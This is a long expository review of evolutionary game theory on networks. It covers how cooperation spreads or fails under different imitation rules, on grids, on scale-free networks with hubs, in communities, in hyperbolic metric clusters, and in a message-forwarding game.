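Simultaneous copying produces constantly changing patterns only for some payoffs. In *From Local Payoffs to Global Instabilities*, Aydogmus (2026) mapped these payoffs for best-neighbour imitation on the four-neighbour grid by running two copies of a population that differed at only a few sites and tracking the difference over time. If the difference never disappears, the population is chaotic, because a small change alters its whole future.

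In some games the difference grew at first, then vanished as the clusters stopped changing. In a few, a tiny difference died out but a larger one lasted, even in runs of 100,000 rounds.

With R = 1 and P = 0, lasting chaos requires T > 4/3, above which defectors with three cooperating neighbours can start to erode clusters from within. It also requires S > 2T − 3. When S is lower than this, a cooperator that sticks out from a border earns 3 + S, less than the 2T earned by a defector beside it, and borders stop moving.

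In the prisoner's dilemma, where S is negative, these two limits leave only a small triangle of games, with T between 4/3 and 3/2 and S between −1/3 and 0. The limits were the same whether 20, 50 or 80 percent of players cooperated at first. Yang, Rong and Wang saw chains of defectors grow and break endlessly in the same range of T, although their players updated their strategies in turn.

Aydogmus did not map one-at-a-time updating, and expects random copying to blur these sharp boundaries. The limits would also be different with eight neighbours.

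### The rule b/c > k

In most of the models so far, payoffs strongly influence who copies whom. *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs* (Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, 2006) instead studies weak selection, in which the game has only a slight influence. As before, a cooperator gives up c to give each neighbour b, and k is the number of neighbours. A player's fitness, which determines how often others adopt its strategy, is 1 − w + w · payoff, where w is a small number such as 0.01.

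They compared three rules, with names that come from biology:

| Rule | What happens in one step | Selection favours cooperation if |
|---|---|---|
| Death-birth | A random player drops its strategy and copies a neighbour, with a probability proportional to the neighbour's fitness | b/c > k |
| Imitation | The same, except that the player may also keep its own strategy, in proportion to its own fitness | b/c > k + 2 |
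| Birth-death | A player, more often a fit one, passes its strategy to a random neighbour | Never |

Here, selection favours cooperation if a single cooperator placed at random among N − 1 defectors has a probability above 1/N of its strategy taking over the population, and a single defector among N − 1 cooperators has a probability below 1/N. The threshold is 1/N because, if payoffs had no effect, each player's strategy would be equally likely to take over.

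For this game and death-birth updating, the formula that Ohtsuki and colleagues derive for large populations simplifies to about

1/N + w(b − kc)/2

With N = 100, k = 4, b = 5, c = 1 and w = 0.01, a lone cooperator has about a 1.5 percent chance of taking over the network, compared with 1 percent without selection. So a lone cooperator nearly always fails, even when selection favours cooperation.

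The k in the rule comes from how strategies cluster under weak selection. When a cooperator and a defector compete to fill the same empty site, each has k − 1 other neighbours, and on average the cooperator has one more cooperator among them than the defector does. That extra neighbour gives the cooperator b, but the cooperator loses c for each of its k neighbours, so it has the higher payoff if b > kc.

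Under birth-death updating, a cooperator competes with a neighbouring defector. The cooperator again has one more cooperator among its other neighbours than the defector does, but the defector also has the cooperator itself as a neighbour, so both receive the same benefits. Only the cooperator bears the cost of cooperating, so the defector always has the advantage.

The outcome therefore depends on whether players compete with their direct neighbours or with players two links away. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* derives the same condition for death-birth updating and for a rule in which a random player reproduces and its offspring tends to replace the least fit neighbour. Under the Fermi rule, a player compares itself with one direct neighbour. Roca and colleagues note that under weak selection such a comparison never lets cooperators win a prisoner's dilemma on random networks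 where everyone has the same number of neighbours.

The derivation assumes a large population and a network without loops. Ohtsuki and colleagues ran simulations with 100 and 500 players, a million runs per setting. The results agreed well with the derivation on grids and several other networks, but b/c had to be somewhat above k, especially in the smaller population. *Evolution of cooperation in multiplex interaction networks* (2026) reports that simultaneous and one-at-a-time updating can lead to consistent conditions when payoffs affect imitation only weakly.

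### How the rule differs from an advancing border

Under best-neighbour imitation, an advancing border starts with a seed cluster and moves with certainty. The b/c > k rule for death-birth updating describes a small improvement in the odds of a single cooperator, which best-neighbour imitation would eliminate in the first round. With eight neighbours, a straight edge advances under best-neighbour imitation when b/c is above 4, while death-birth updating needs b/c above 8. With four neighbours, the thresholds are 2 and 4.

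On a ring, where each player has two neighbours, the descendants of one cooperator always form a single unbroken cluster, so cooperation spreads only if the ends of that cluster move outwards. Ohtsuki and colleagues calculate that under weak selection the cluster tends to expand if b/c is above 2 with death-birth updating, or above 4 with imitation updating. With birth-death updating, it tends to shrink. On other networks the cluster usually breaks into pieces, so there is no single border to follow.

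Cooper, Dyer and Mohanaraj (2011), in *On the Imitation Strategy for Games on Graphs*, proved that if everyone on a large ring uses payoff-proportional copying at the same time, starting from a random arrangement with R = 1 and P = 0, the population almost certainly ends in full defection when T > S + 1. Every prisoner's dilemma meets this condition, because T is above 1 and S is below 0. Cooperation therefore almost certainly dies out even if the benefit is a hundred times the cost, whereas death-birth updating on the same ring favours cooperation once b/c exceeds 2.

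Cooper and colleagues also point out that the chance of takeover from a single player doesn't show what happens when cooperators arrive in pairs or larger groups, or how long a takeover takes. *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs* (Chen, McAvoy and Nowak, 2016) addresses the first gap by extending the analysis to any starting arrangement. Birth-death updating never favours cooperation from any of these arrangements, even a large cluster.

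### Group games on any network

The birth-death result is specific to games between pairs. In *Public goods games on any population structure*, Wang and Su (2026) derived the corresponding condition for public goods games. As in Roca and Helbing's model, each player belongs to the groups centred on itself and on each neighbour, and r is the factor that multiplies contributions. For each network and copying rule, Wang and Su calculated the value of r above which weak selection favours cooperation.

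They applied their condition to all 12,111 connected networks of three to eight players. In the group game, every network except the fully connected ones could favour cooperation under all three updating rules they tested. In the pairwise game, no network favoured cooperation under birth-death updating or comparison with a random neighbour, and more than half did not under death-birth updating.

Part of this advantage comes from contributors getting back a share of their own contribution. For example, Wang and Su find that a large star, in which many outer players are linked only to one central player, favours cooperation under every rule when r is above 4. An outer player contributes one unit to its own group of two and one to the large central group. It gets back r/2 from the first and almost nothing from the second, so when r is above 4 it gets back more than it contributes and there is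 no longer a dilemma.

On other networks, selection favours cooperation in the group game even when players lose on each unit they contribute. On the eight-neighbour grid, groups have nine members, so contributors lose on each unit when r is below 9, but under death-birth updating selection favours cooperation from about r = 5.8. Wang and Su also applied their condition to four observed networks, including those of 16 allied tribes in New Guinea and 29 Australian schoolchildren. The r needed for selection to favour cooperation was between 1.4 and 2.3 times the average number of neighbours.

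### Fluctuating conditions at the border

All these models assume that conditions are the same everywhere and never change. *Effects of spatial environmental noise on evolution of cooperation* (Kim, Son and Park, 2026) lets conditions vary in a model where players die and reproduce instead of copying each other. The players live on a line of sites, some of which are empty. A player is less likely to die if its payoff is high or its site is good. When a site is empty, an adjacent player's offspring fills it, usually with the parent's strategy.

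When a player dies at the border between a cluster of cooperators and a cluster of defectors, both clusters grow into the gap. Cooperators at the border die more often than the defectors they face, because helping neighbours who give nothing back lowers their payoff. But a cluster of cooperators grows faster as a whole, so it tends to fill more of the gap. The border stays in place on average when these two effects balance.

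Kim and colleagues then made the quality of every site change at random in each round. A bad round adds more deaths than an equally good round prevents, so the average death rate rises for everyone. As a result, cooperators came to dominate at some combinations of cost and average site quality where defectors had dominated before. The fluctuations also widened the range of conditions in which the whole population dies out, so they helped cooperators only where sites were good enough on average.

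When each site instead had a permanently good or bad quality, the boundary between conditions that favour cooperators and those that favour defectors hardly moved. Kim and colleagues attribute this to drawing each site's quality independently, which mixed good and bad sites too finely to form favourable or unfavourable stretches. They have not yet tested whether larger patches would move the boundary.

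## What changes on networks with hubs and communities?

Most of the simulations so far gave every player the same number of neighbours. On many real networks, including the Internet, most members have few links and a small number of hubs have very many. Because a player's payoff adds up across its links, a hub can earn more than its neighbours, who then copy it.

Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006), in *Evolutionary dynamics of social dilemmas in structured heterogeneous populations*, compare a cooperator with N1 neighbours and a defector with N2 neighbours, each of whom has n defecting neighbours. With R = 1 and P = 0, their totals are

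cooperator: N1 − n + n·S

defector: (N2 − n)·T

Suppose T = 1.5, S = −0.5 and n = 3. If both players have six neighbours, the cooperator earns 1.5 and the defector 4.5. If the cooperator has 20 neighbours instead, it earns 15.5, and the defector has a reason to copy it.

A defector gains more than a cooperator does from each extra neighbour who cooperates. But neighbours imitate the hub, so a defecting hub ends up surrounded by defectors, from whom it earns nothing, while a cooperating hub gains cooperating neighbours and earns more.

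Hubs are most prominent on scale-free networks, where the share of players with k neighbours is proportional to k^(−γ). A lower exponent γ means a more uneven network. Players with 40 neighbours are a thousand times rarer than players with four when γ is 3, but only a hundred times rarer when γ is 2. Researchers often build such networks with the Barabási–Albert model, which adds players one at a time and links each newcomer preferentially to players who already have many links. The resulting network has an exponent of 3, and its oldest players become hubs with links to one another.

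*Does the scale-free topology favor the emergence of cooperation?* recounts Santos and Pacheco's 2005 report that cooperation was the dominant strategy on these networks over the whole range of payoffs they tried. With Lenaerts, they then simulated 10,000 players with four neighbours on average, using payoff-proportional copying. They also shuffled the links at random but kept each player's number of neighbours the same. Cooperators did better on the shuffled networks than in a population where everyone meets everyone, and better still on the original networks, where the hubs are linked to each other.

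In both cases a negative S hurt cooperators more than a high T did. A cooperating hub receives S from each defecting neighbour, and it may have dozens of them. If half of its 50 neighbours defect, it earns 25 when S is 0 and nothing when S is −1.

### Two hubs, one of which defects

Li, Wu and colleagues (2009), in *Prisoner's dilemma in structured scale-free networks*, use a small network to explain why links between hubs matter. Two hubs are neighbours, and each also has 49 "leaves", players whose only neighbour is that hub. One hub defects and everyone else cooperates, with T = 1.5, R = 1 and P = S = 0. Under payoff-proportional copying, the probability that a player copies a neighbour that earned more is the difference in their payoffs divided by 75 (T times the hub's 50 neighbours).

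1. The defecting hub earns 50 × 1.5 = 75. Its leaves earn nothing and can look only at the hub, so each copies it with certainty. The cooperating hub earns 49. It looks at the other hub only once in 50 turns and then copies it with probability 26/75, so its risk of switching is about 0.7 percent per turn.
2. Once its leaves defect, the defecting hub earns only 1.5, from the cooperating hub. It now has a 1.3 percent chance per turn of copying that hub, which still earns 49. It has no chance of copying its leaves, who earn nothing.
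3. When it does switch, it earns 1 from the other hub, while each of its defecting leaves earns 1.5. The leaves therefore don't follow at once. A single cooperating leaf would raise the hub's total to 2, and the others could then start to copy it.

Li and colleagues don't discuss the delay in the third step, but in their simulations leaves also adopt one another's strategies with probability 0.1, which can produce that first cooperating leaf. Averaged over 1,000 runs, cooperation around the defecting hub fell almost to zero and then recovered completely.

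The example depends on slow copying between the hubs. Under best-neighbour imitation, the cooperating hub would compare its own payoff of 49 with a neighbour's 75 and defect in the first round. Everyone would be defecting after the second round.

The spread of cooperation from one hub to another also depends on the hubs being neighbours. When Li and colleagues put a chain of ten players between them, the star around the defecting hub stayed almost entirely defecting. That hub can compare itself only with its leaves and the first player in the chain, who earns at most 1 when it cooperates. The hub earns 1.5 from that player, so it never sees a cooperator who earns more.

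The same contrast appears in large networks. Li and colleagues compared the Barabási–Albert model with a "structured" scale-free network that also has an exponent of 3. The shortest path between two hubs with at least 50 neighbours passed through slightly more than one other player on average in the Barabási–Albert network, and through more than 100 in the structured one. When players had eight neighbours on average and T = 2, about 40 percent cooperated in the Barabási–Albert network and none did in the structured network, even though the structured network has far more triangles.

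*Evolutionary Dynamics with Self-Interaction Learning in Networked Systems* (2025) likewise identifies two stars joined at their hubs as a structure that helps cooperation take over a whole network.

### Where lasting cooperators gather

In *Dynamical Organization of Cooperation in Complex Topologies*, Gómez-Gardeñes, Campillo and colleagues looked at which players keep cooperating. They simulated 4,000 players with four neighbours on average, on Barabási–Albert and random networks, with R = 1 and P = S = 0. After at least 5,000 rounds, they followed each player for another 10,000. During that time, some always cooperated, some always defected, and the rest kept switching.

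Players who kept switching always separated lasting cooperators from lasting defectors. A cluster of lasting cooperators is stable if each member with m cooperating neighbours has no defecting neighbour with more than m/T cooperating neighbours. The same comparison determined what happened to a star on Segovia-Martin's random network, and it shows why hubs are hard to convert. At T = 1.6, a cooperator with four cooperating neighbours is at risk from a defector with three, but a cooperating hub with 40 is safe from any defector with 25 or fewer.

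On the scale-free networks, the lasting cooperators always formed a single cluster that contained the hubs, whatever the value of T. The hubs connected smaller groups that would otherwise have been separate. As T rose, the cluster lost its outer members first and its hubs last, so cooperation declined gradually.

On the random networks, lasting cooperators formed a single cluster only when T was slightly above 1. At higher values they split into several clusters with more members exposed to switching players, and cooperation then collapsed abruptly. Clusters of lasting defectors merged into one as T rose on random networks, but on scale-free networks they remained separate until defectors occupied the whole network.

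Cooperators can form a single cluster only if the hubs can reach one another. Yun, Masuda and Kahng (2010), in *Diversity and critical behavior in prisoner's dilemma game*, tested this on an artificial scale-free network by adding shortcuts at random between separated hubs. Without shortcuts, few players were lasting cooperators even at T = 1, and they formed separate clusters, mostly around hubs. At T = 1.7, a giant cluster began to form when about a tenth of the shortcuts were present. With all the shortcuts, nearly every player was a lasting cooperator until T reached a threshold, where cooperation dropped suddenly.

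Adding shortcuts merges clusters, much as adding black squares to a chessboard joins islands of black. As shortcuts were added or T fell, the largest cluster grew gradually when p was below about 0.4 and suddenly when p was higher. With every shortcut present, even a hub that started among defectors eventually cooperated with another hub.

### Cooperation spreads from players with many neighbours to those with fewer

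These simulations began with cooperators on half the sites. In *Hierarchical invasion of cooperation in complex networks* (Vilone, Capraro and Ramasco, 2017), only the players with exactly k0 neighbours started as cooperators. The payoffs were T = 1.4, R = 1 and S = 0, and P was usually 0.05. Most networks had 1,000 players, who took turns and used best-neighbour imitation.

On a very uneven network, with a degree exponent of 1.6, cooperators became a majority of the population if the initial cooperators were the largest hubs. With an exponent of 2.7, cooperation did best when the initial cooperators had an intermediate number of neighbours. On random networks, cooperation always stayed very low. Cooperators increased from their initial number only on networks with an exponent below 3.

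Starters need links to each other as well as many neighbours who can imitate them. If links form at random, the average number of other starters among a starter's k0 neighbours is proportional to k0^(2−γ). With an exponent γ of 1.6, that number rises with k0, so larger hubs also form a better-connected group. With 2.7 it falls, because players with that many neighbours become too scarce. When Vilone and colleagues fixed the number of starters instead of using everyone with k0 neighbours, cooperation either died out or took over the entire network. It died out when a few poorly connected players started it and took over when the same number of hubs did.

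Pinheiro, Pacheco and Santos found that networks where everyone has a similar number of neighbours turn the prisoner's dilemma into a situation where cooperators and defectors coexist, as in a snowdrift game. Uneven networks turn it into a coordination problem, like a stag hunt.

Cooperation spread mostly from well-connected players to less connected ones. In the switches to cooperation that Vilone and colleagues recorded, the copied player had more links than its imitator about 98 percent of the time under best-neighbour imitation and 69 percent under payoff-proportional copying. Some bias towards well-connected players is inevitable, because hubs are neighbours of many players. On this network, a player's neighbours had on average 1.59 times as many links as the player. But the copied cooperators had about seven times as many links as their imitators under best-neighbour imitation, and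 5.8 times as many under payoff-proportional copying.

### What can take the hubs' advantage away

All of this assumes that players compare total payoffs. If they compare the average payoff per game, a cooperating hub can earn no more than R = 1. A leaf that defects against it averages T, say 1.5, so the hub may copy the leaf. If they compared total payoffs, the same leaf would compare its 1.5 with the hub's total of nearly 50.

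Vilone and colleagues repeated their simulations using average payoffs. Cooperators survived only if the initial cooperators had very few neighbours, and the few defectors who switched mostly copied players with fewer neighbours than they had.

A cost for each game played has a similar effect. In *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation*, Masuda found that even a relatively small cost removed the benefit of uneven networks. On a grid the cost changes nothing, since everyone pays the same amount. But if each game costs 0.5 and S = 0, a cooperating hub with 50 neighbours, 20 of whom cooperate, loses 5 in total, while a player with one neighbour loses at most 0.5. Players with few neighbours then earn more, and others imitate them.

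Hubs also lose influence when players tend to copy common behaviour. In *Conformity Hinders the Evolution of Cooperation on Scale-Free Networks*, Peña, Volken and colleagues (2009) let players copy locally common behaviour as well as successful behaviour. With enough conformity, less-connected neighbours could change the hubs' behaviour, and scale-free networks no longer strongly promoted cooperation.

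An established cooperative majority still depends on its hubs. According to *Social Dilemmas and Cooperation in Complex Networks*, a little random noise did not disturb such a population, but making one to five cooperating hubs defect could set off avalanches of defection. A defecting hub may eventually undermine itself, as in the double star, but it can do considerable damage first.

Scale-free networks favor cooperation less generally than the first results suggested. Zhang, Aziz-Alaoui and colleagues (2014), in *Emergence of Cooperation in Non-scale-free Networks*, describe a setting in which random networks can support cooperation better than scale-free ones. They also cite an experiment with human players in which uneven networks did not help cooperation.

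### How communities decide the outcome

Many social networks also consist of communities, groups with many links inside them and fewer links to other groups. Lozano, Arenas and Sánchez (2008), in *Mesoscopic Structure Conditions the Emergence of Cooperation on Social Networks*, simulated the game on two real networks. The first linked 1,133 e-mail addresses at a Spanish university if their owners had written to each other. The second linked 10,680 users of the encryption program PGP if they had vouched for each other's keys. Half the players cooperated at first, P and S were 0, and all players updated at the same time by best-neighbour imitation.

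On the e-mail network, almost everyone cooperated when T was close to 1, but only about 15 percent did when T was close to 2. On the PGP network, the share of cooperators changed by at most about 10 percent until T reached 2. The numbers of neighbours don't explain this difference, because the two networks behaved much alike when Lozano and colleagues rewired both at random but kept each player's number of neighbours.

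Communities in the e-mail network had many links to one another, and their members had similar numbers of neighbours. Communities in the PGP network had few links to one another, and many contained a local hub, a player with far more neighbours than the rest of its community. Most members of such a community are neighbours of the local hub and tend to copy it. If one of them copies an outsider instead, the hub makes it harder for the new strategy to spread.

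To test this explanation, Lozano and colleagues built four artificial networks, each with 10,000 players in 75 communities.

| | Few links between communities | Many links between communities |
|---|---|---|
| **Communities with local hubs** | About half cooperate, as at the start, whatever T is | Cooperation is high |
| **Communities without local hubs** | Cooperation peaks lower and falls most sharply as T rises | Cooperation falls steeply as T rises |

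Local hubs made cooperation less sensitive to T, and links between communities raised the level of cooperation. The network most like the PGP one was very stable, but its share of cooperators barely changed from the initial 50%. Local hubs can protect a defecting community from its neighbours just as well as a cooperating one, so a takeover also needs links through which successful communities can influence the others.

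Lozano and colleagues got qualitatively the same results with payoff-proportional copying, although cooperation fell more abruptly on the e-mail network and somewhat more steeply on the PGP network.

### The hidden map of a network

Communities have boundaries, but a network can also have neighbourhoods that blend into one another, as on a grid. In *Metric clusters in evolutionary games on scale-free networks*, Kleineberg (2017) looked for clusters of cooperators in such neighbourhoods. He started from the fact that real networks contain many triangles, in which three players are all linked to one another. If two players are each close to a third, they are also fairly close to each other, so a network where nearby players tend to link up has many triangles. Earlier work had shown the reverse, that many triangles imply that the players have positions on some underlying map.

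For scale-free networks, the map is a disc. The closer a player is to the centre, the more popular it is, so hubs lie near the centre. Players at similar angles are alike in ways that make links between them likely. On the Internet's map, for example, networks from the same country lie close together.

The disc follows hyperbolic geometry. If two players lie at distances r1 and r2 from the centre and their angles differ by Δθ, the distance x between them is given by

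cosh x = cosh r1 · cosh r2 − sinh r1 · sinh r2 · cos Δθ

Unless the players are very close to each other or to the centre, this is approximately

x ≈ r1 + r2 + 2 ln sin(Δθ/2)

Popularity can therefore make up for a lack of similarity. The probability that the two players have a link is

p = 1 / (1 + e^((x − L)/(2τ)))

where L is the radius of the disc and τ determines how much chance there is in the links. Two players at a distance of exactly L have an even chance of being neighbours. When τ is low, nearly all links join players closer than that, and the network has many triangles.

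Suppose L is 20. Two ordinary players, each at distance 18 from the centre, have at least an even chance of a link only if their angles differ by less than 0.04 degrees. If one of them is a hub at distance 8, the limit is 5.7 degrees, about 150 times as wide. Ordinary players therefore mostly have neighbours who are similar to them, while hubs have neighbours across a much wider range of angles.

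To place a real network on the map, researchers look for the positions that would make its actual links most probable.

### Fewer links for defectors to exploit

Kleineberg first simulated the prisoner's dilemma with T = 1.2 and S = −0.2 on artificial networks of this kind, with an exponent of 2.8. Half the players, chosen at random, cooperated at first. All players updated simultaneously by the Fermi rule with K = 0.5.

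Cooperation fell at first, as it does on a grid, and the remaining cooperators became concentrated at certain angles. Cooperation then spread from these groups to nearby players. Some of the 1,000 runs settled with cooperators and defectors on separate parts of the map, and in others nearly everyone cooperated. Near-full cooperation became more common as the runs went on, and Kleineberg concludes that cooperators cluster on the map on the way to it.

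Kleineberg calls cooperators who lie close together at similar angles a metric cluster. The members of an ordinary connected cluster are linked to one another, but their angles can be spread all around the circle. In his example, a small network where a quarter of the players cooperate, cooperators had 125 links to defectors when they formed an ordinary connected cluster and 53 when they formed a metric cluster.

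At T = 1.5 and S = −0.5, defectors would earn 187.5 in total from the 125 links, and cooperators would lose 62.5. From the 53 links, defectors would earn 79.5 and cooperators would lose 26.5. Most of the 53 links lie near the edge of the metric cluster, so most of its members are linked only to other cooperators, like those inside a block on a grid.

Larger metric clusters have proportionally less border, which helps protect the cooperators inside them. Hubs weaken this protection because their links reach far across the map and often join cooperators to distant defectors. Networks with more triangles have fewer long links, which strengthens the protection.

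### Hubs against metric clusters

To compare the two, Kleineberg always made half the players cooperators and changed only where he put them. He scattered them at random, favoured hubs by choosing players with probability proportional to their number of neighbours, or made everyone on one half of the circle cooperate. He tried many values of T and S on two real networks. One linked organisations' networks that exchange Internet traffic, and the other linked researchers who had written papers together on molecular networks.

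| | Internet | Co-authors |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 5,162 | 1,905 |
| Average number of neighbours | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| Exponent γ | 2.1 | 3.9 |
| Share of a player's pairs of neighbours that are linked | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| Start that sustained cooperation over the wider range of payoffs | Hubs | Metric cluster |

On the Internet, cooperation survived at some payoffs only if it started on the hubs. On the co-author network, it survived at some payoffs only if it started in a metric cluster, and there were no payoffs at which it survived only if it started on the hubs. The co-author network's exponent is outside the range of 2 to 3 that Kleineberg gives for scale-free networks, but an artificial network with an exponent of 2.9 behaved similarly.

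"Sustained" here means that more than 30 percent of players cooperated at the end, on average over 50 runs. Half of them cooperated at the beginning, so cooperation could fall and still count as sustained. The comparison shows which starting condition protects cooperators better, but a takeover would require much more cooperation than this.

### A cluster that survives without growing

In a harsher test, Kleineberg fixed the payoffs at T = 1.5 and S = −0.5 and varied the network, using 20,000 players with about six neighbours each. Scattered cooperators nearly disappeared, and so did an ordinary connected cluster of cooperators containing half the players, which shows that being connected isn't enough for cooperators to survive.

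Starting with cooperators on the hubs led to a highly cooperative population if the network was uneven enough, and more triangles helped cooperation. On less uneven networks that were still scale-free, the hubs lost their influence and defectors won. Metric clusters of cooperators survived on the less uneven networks but broke down when there were too many large hubs.

Kleineberg gives three approximate conditions that favour the survival of a metric cluster:

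- It has more than about 1,000 members.
- On average, more than half the pairs of a player's neighbours are linked.
- The exponent of the network is above about 2.5.

The Internet fails the second and third conditions. The co-author network meets both, and half of that network is about 950 people, so the first condition isn't a sharp limit. The number of members in a cluster seems to matter more than their share of the population. When Kleineberg divided the same number of cooperators among more, smaller clusters, fewer survived. The results for networks of different sizes also matched once he compared clusters with the same number of members.

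Even the largest metric clusters did not take over in this game. As the network grew, the final share of cooperators rose and levelled off near 50 percent, the starting share, with the cluster and the defectors each keeping their half of the map.

The edge condition for an eight-neighbour grid separates Kleineberg's two games in the same way. In the milder game, an edge cooperator would earn 5 + 3S = 4.4 and the defector facing it 3T = 3.6, so the border would advance. In the harsher game, they would earn 3.5 and 4.5, so the border would not advance. This comparison is only suggestive, because his players had a different number of neighbours and copied probabilistically.

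Kleineberg argues that a clustered start may be more realistic than a random one, since similar members of a network often behave alike. But all his simulations began with half the population cooperating, so they don't show whether a much smaller metric cluster could spread through a network. He and Helbing studied that question in a game about forwarding messages on the same kind of map.

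## Can a few cooperators placed together bring a whole network to cooperate?

*Collective navigation of complex networks* (Kleineberg and Helbing, 2017) simulates players who pass on messages for one another. The players have positions on the same kind of hidden map as in Kleineberg's prisoner's dilemma, and their links never change. In a run that began with 15 percent cooperators, clusters of cooperators grew and merged until nearly everyone cooperated. This is the clearest case of a takeover on a fixed network, though the game is more favorable to cooperators than a prisoner's dilemma.

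### Passing a message along

In greedy routing, a player with a message passes it to whichever neighbour is closest to the target on the map, and that neighbour does the same. Players need to know only the positions of their own neighbours and of the target, so the method could help route traffic on a fast-growing Internet. Even when everyone takes part, some messages are lost because they return to a player who has already had them.

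Each player who forwards a message loses 1. If the message arrives, everyone on the chain, including the recipient, gets an equal share of a value b. Cooperators forward messages and defectors ignore them, so one defector along the way stops the delivery, and everyone who has already forwarded the message is left with a loss of 1. The recipient gets its share even if it is a defector, because it has nothing to forward.

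Suppose b = 25 and A sends a message to D through B and C. If the message arrives, each of the four gets 25/4 = 6.25, and A, B and C each lose 1 for sending it.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone cooperates | 5.25 | 5.25 | 5.25 | 6.25 |
| Only D defects | 5.25 | 5.25 | 5.25 | 6.25 |
| Only C defects | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Only B defects | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each round has as many messages as players, and each message has a random sender and a random target. The players then add up their payoffs and all update at once by the Fermi rule with K = 1.

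### When does it pay to forward a message?

C always gains by forwarding, because nobody after C can stop the delivery. B gains only if C also forwards. If each player forwards with probability x, forwarding earns B an average of 6.25x − 1, which is positive when x is above 0.16. A gains only if both B and C forward, so A's average is 6.25x² − 1, which is positive when x is above 0.4. In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns more whatever the value of x.

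Kleineberg and Helbing therefore compare each chain to a coordination game, the family that includes the stag hunt. *Jump-starting coordination in a stag hunt* (2016) defines a many-player stag hunt as one where the payoff from cooperating rises with the number of cooperators, while the payoff from defecting is constant. The forwarding game differs a little, because defectors also receive more messages when others cooperate, but a cooperator in the same position would receive those messages too. A defector saves only the cost of sending messages, and it gives up its share of the messages that would have arrived if it had sent them.

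This makes a lone defector much weaker than on a grid, where it earns more than anyone nearby. Suppose everyone else cooperates and every message takes three steps. An average cooperator receives one message per round and sends three, which earns it 6.25 + 3 × 5.25 = 22. An average defector earns only the 6.25 for receiving a message. A cooperator that compares itself with this defector copies it about once in seven million comparisons.

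### From 15 percent to nearly everyone

The run used an artificial network with an exponent of 2.5 and 3,000 players, each with about six neighbours. The value of a delivery was 25, and the first cooperators started in random places.

Cooperation fell at first, as it does on a grid. When 15 percent of players cooperate at random, a message that needs two players between sender and target gets past both only 0.15² = 2.25 percent of the time. A message that gets through creates a value of 25, so the average value per message is about 0.56, while the senders pay an average of 1.17. Cooperators therefore lose money by sending messages, and defectors who do nothing earn more.

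At the same time, clusters of cooperators formed at certain angles on the map. Messages between members of a cluster take short routes, so they could arrive even though hardly any messages crossed the whole network.

As a rough calculation, suppose one cluster contains 15 percent of the players and messages between its members always arrive in three steps. Each such delivery creates 25 − 3 = 22 after costs. Because targets are random, only 15 percent of the messages that members start are for other members. Suppose each of the others costs the cluster 2 before it reaches a defector. Members then average 0.15 × 22 − 0.85 × 2 = 1.6 per round, while most defectors earn nothing. A defector at the border that compares itself with an average member copies it with probability 0.83, and a member that compares itself with the defector copies it with probability 0.17.

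Border defectors in the simulation tended to switch to cooperating, so the clusters grew. Growth also raises the average payoff in a cluster, because more of the random targets are then inside it. On the same assumptions, a cluster's members break even when it contains about 8 percent of the players and average 10 when it contains half of them. Merging helps in the same way. Members of two separate clusters with 10 percent of the players each would average 0.4, but after a merger they could reach one another and would average 2.8.

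A cluster in a prisoner's dilemma has no such advantage, because a cooperator's payoff there depends only on its own neighbours. This may be why Kleineberg's metric clusters levelled off near half the population in his harsher game, while the clusters in the forwarding game grew to cover most of the network.

Kleineberg and Helbing saw the same sequence on the Internet network that Kleineberg used, with b = 30 and again starting from 15 percent cooperators. The clusters partly matched the communities in the network. Helbing and Yu had also seen local clusters before cooperation broke out, but their players could move, and the first cooperators arose through random changes. In the forwarding game, a population of only defectors stays that way because there is no cooperator to copy.

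### Collapse or near-full cooperation

Kleineberg and Helbing simulated artificial networks of 10,000 players 50 times for each combination of b and starting share, and not every run succeeded. They let 250 rounds pass, although the initial phase usually took about 25, and then measured the share of messages that arrived over the next 250.

In every run, either nearly everyone ended up cooperating and most messages arrived, or nearly everyone ended up defecting and the network stopped working. The successful runs came close to the delivery rates of greedy routing with full participation, which are 87 percent of messages on the artificial networks and 92 percent on the Internet.

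When fewer players cooperate, more messages fail, so forwarding brings a lower payoff and more players stop doing it. When more players cooperate, the reverse happens. For most combinations of b and starting share, one outcome was very likely, and a run could go either way only in a narrow band in between. A higher b helps because members of a small cluster can break even with more failed messages. In the rough calculation above, doubling b to 50 lowers the share at which a cluster breaks even from about 8 percent to 4.

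A takeover needed fewer cooperators at the start when the network was more uneven. Once the exponent rose above 2.9, greedy routing quickly became less reliable, even with everyone cooperating, and a takeover became very difficult.

Other coordination games also have a tipping point. Cardillo and Masuda (2019), in *Critical mass effect in evolutionary games triggered by zealots*, simulated 10,000 players who all met one another, some of whom always cooperated and never copied anyone. In a stag hunt, almost none of the ordinary players cooperated until these "zealots" made up about 15 percent of the population, and above that they all did. In a prisoner's dilemma, adding zealots had little effect when everyone met, but on Barabási–Albert networks cooperation rose clearly once more than a quarter of the players were zealots.

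A coordination game can also end in a stable mixture of cooperators and defectors. *Evolutionary network games* (2014) derives a case in which players have different numbers of neighbours and some starting shares lead to this outcome.

### Placing the first cooperators together

Kleineberg and Helbing also tried making everyone within one slice of the map a cooperator, instead of scattering the same number at random. They measured the starting share of cooperators above which more than half the runs succeeded. Placing the first cooperators together lowered this share by up to 50 percent on the artificial networks and up to 24 percent on the Internet. A 50 percent reduction would mean, for example, that 10 percent of players is enough where a random start needs 20 percent.

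The reduction was largest on networks with an exponent of 2.7. The Internet is more uneven, so scattered cooperators already do better there and clustering them helps less.

Grouping the starters matters most when a behaviour needs support from several neighbours. *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off* (2024) compares neighbouring and scattered starters in models where people are more likely to adopt a behaviour if several of their contacts have. On networks with many triangles, the behaviour spread less from scattered starters when people rarely adopted it after contact with just one adopter. When one contact was often enough, scattered starters did better because they reached more people. They also did slightly better on random networks, which have few close neighbourhoods to fill.

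The forwarding game resembles the first case, since a cooperator surrounded by defectors can deliver almost nothing. But the comparison is loose, because the game rewards chains of cooperators rather than cooperators with several cooperating contacts.

### Starting with the hubs

Messages on these maps usually travel from an ordinary player to a hub, across the network, and then to an ordinary player near the target. A hub's choice to cooperate or defect can therefore determine whether many message chains are completed.

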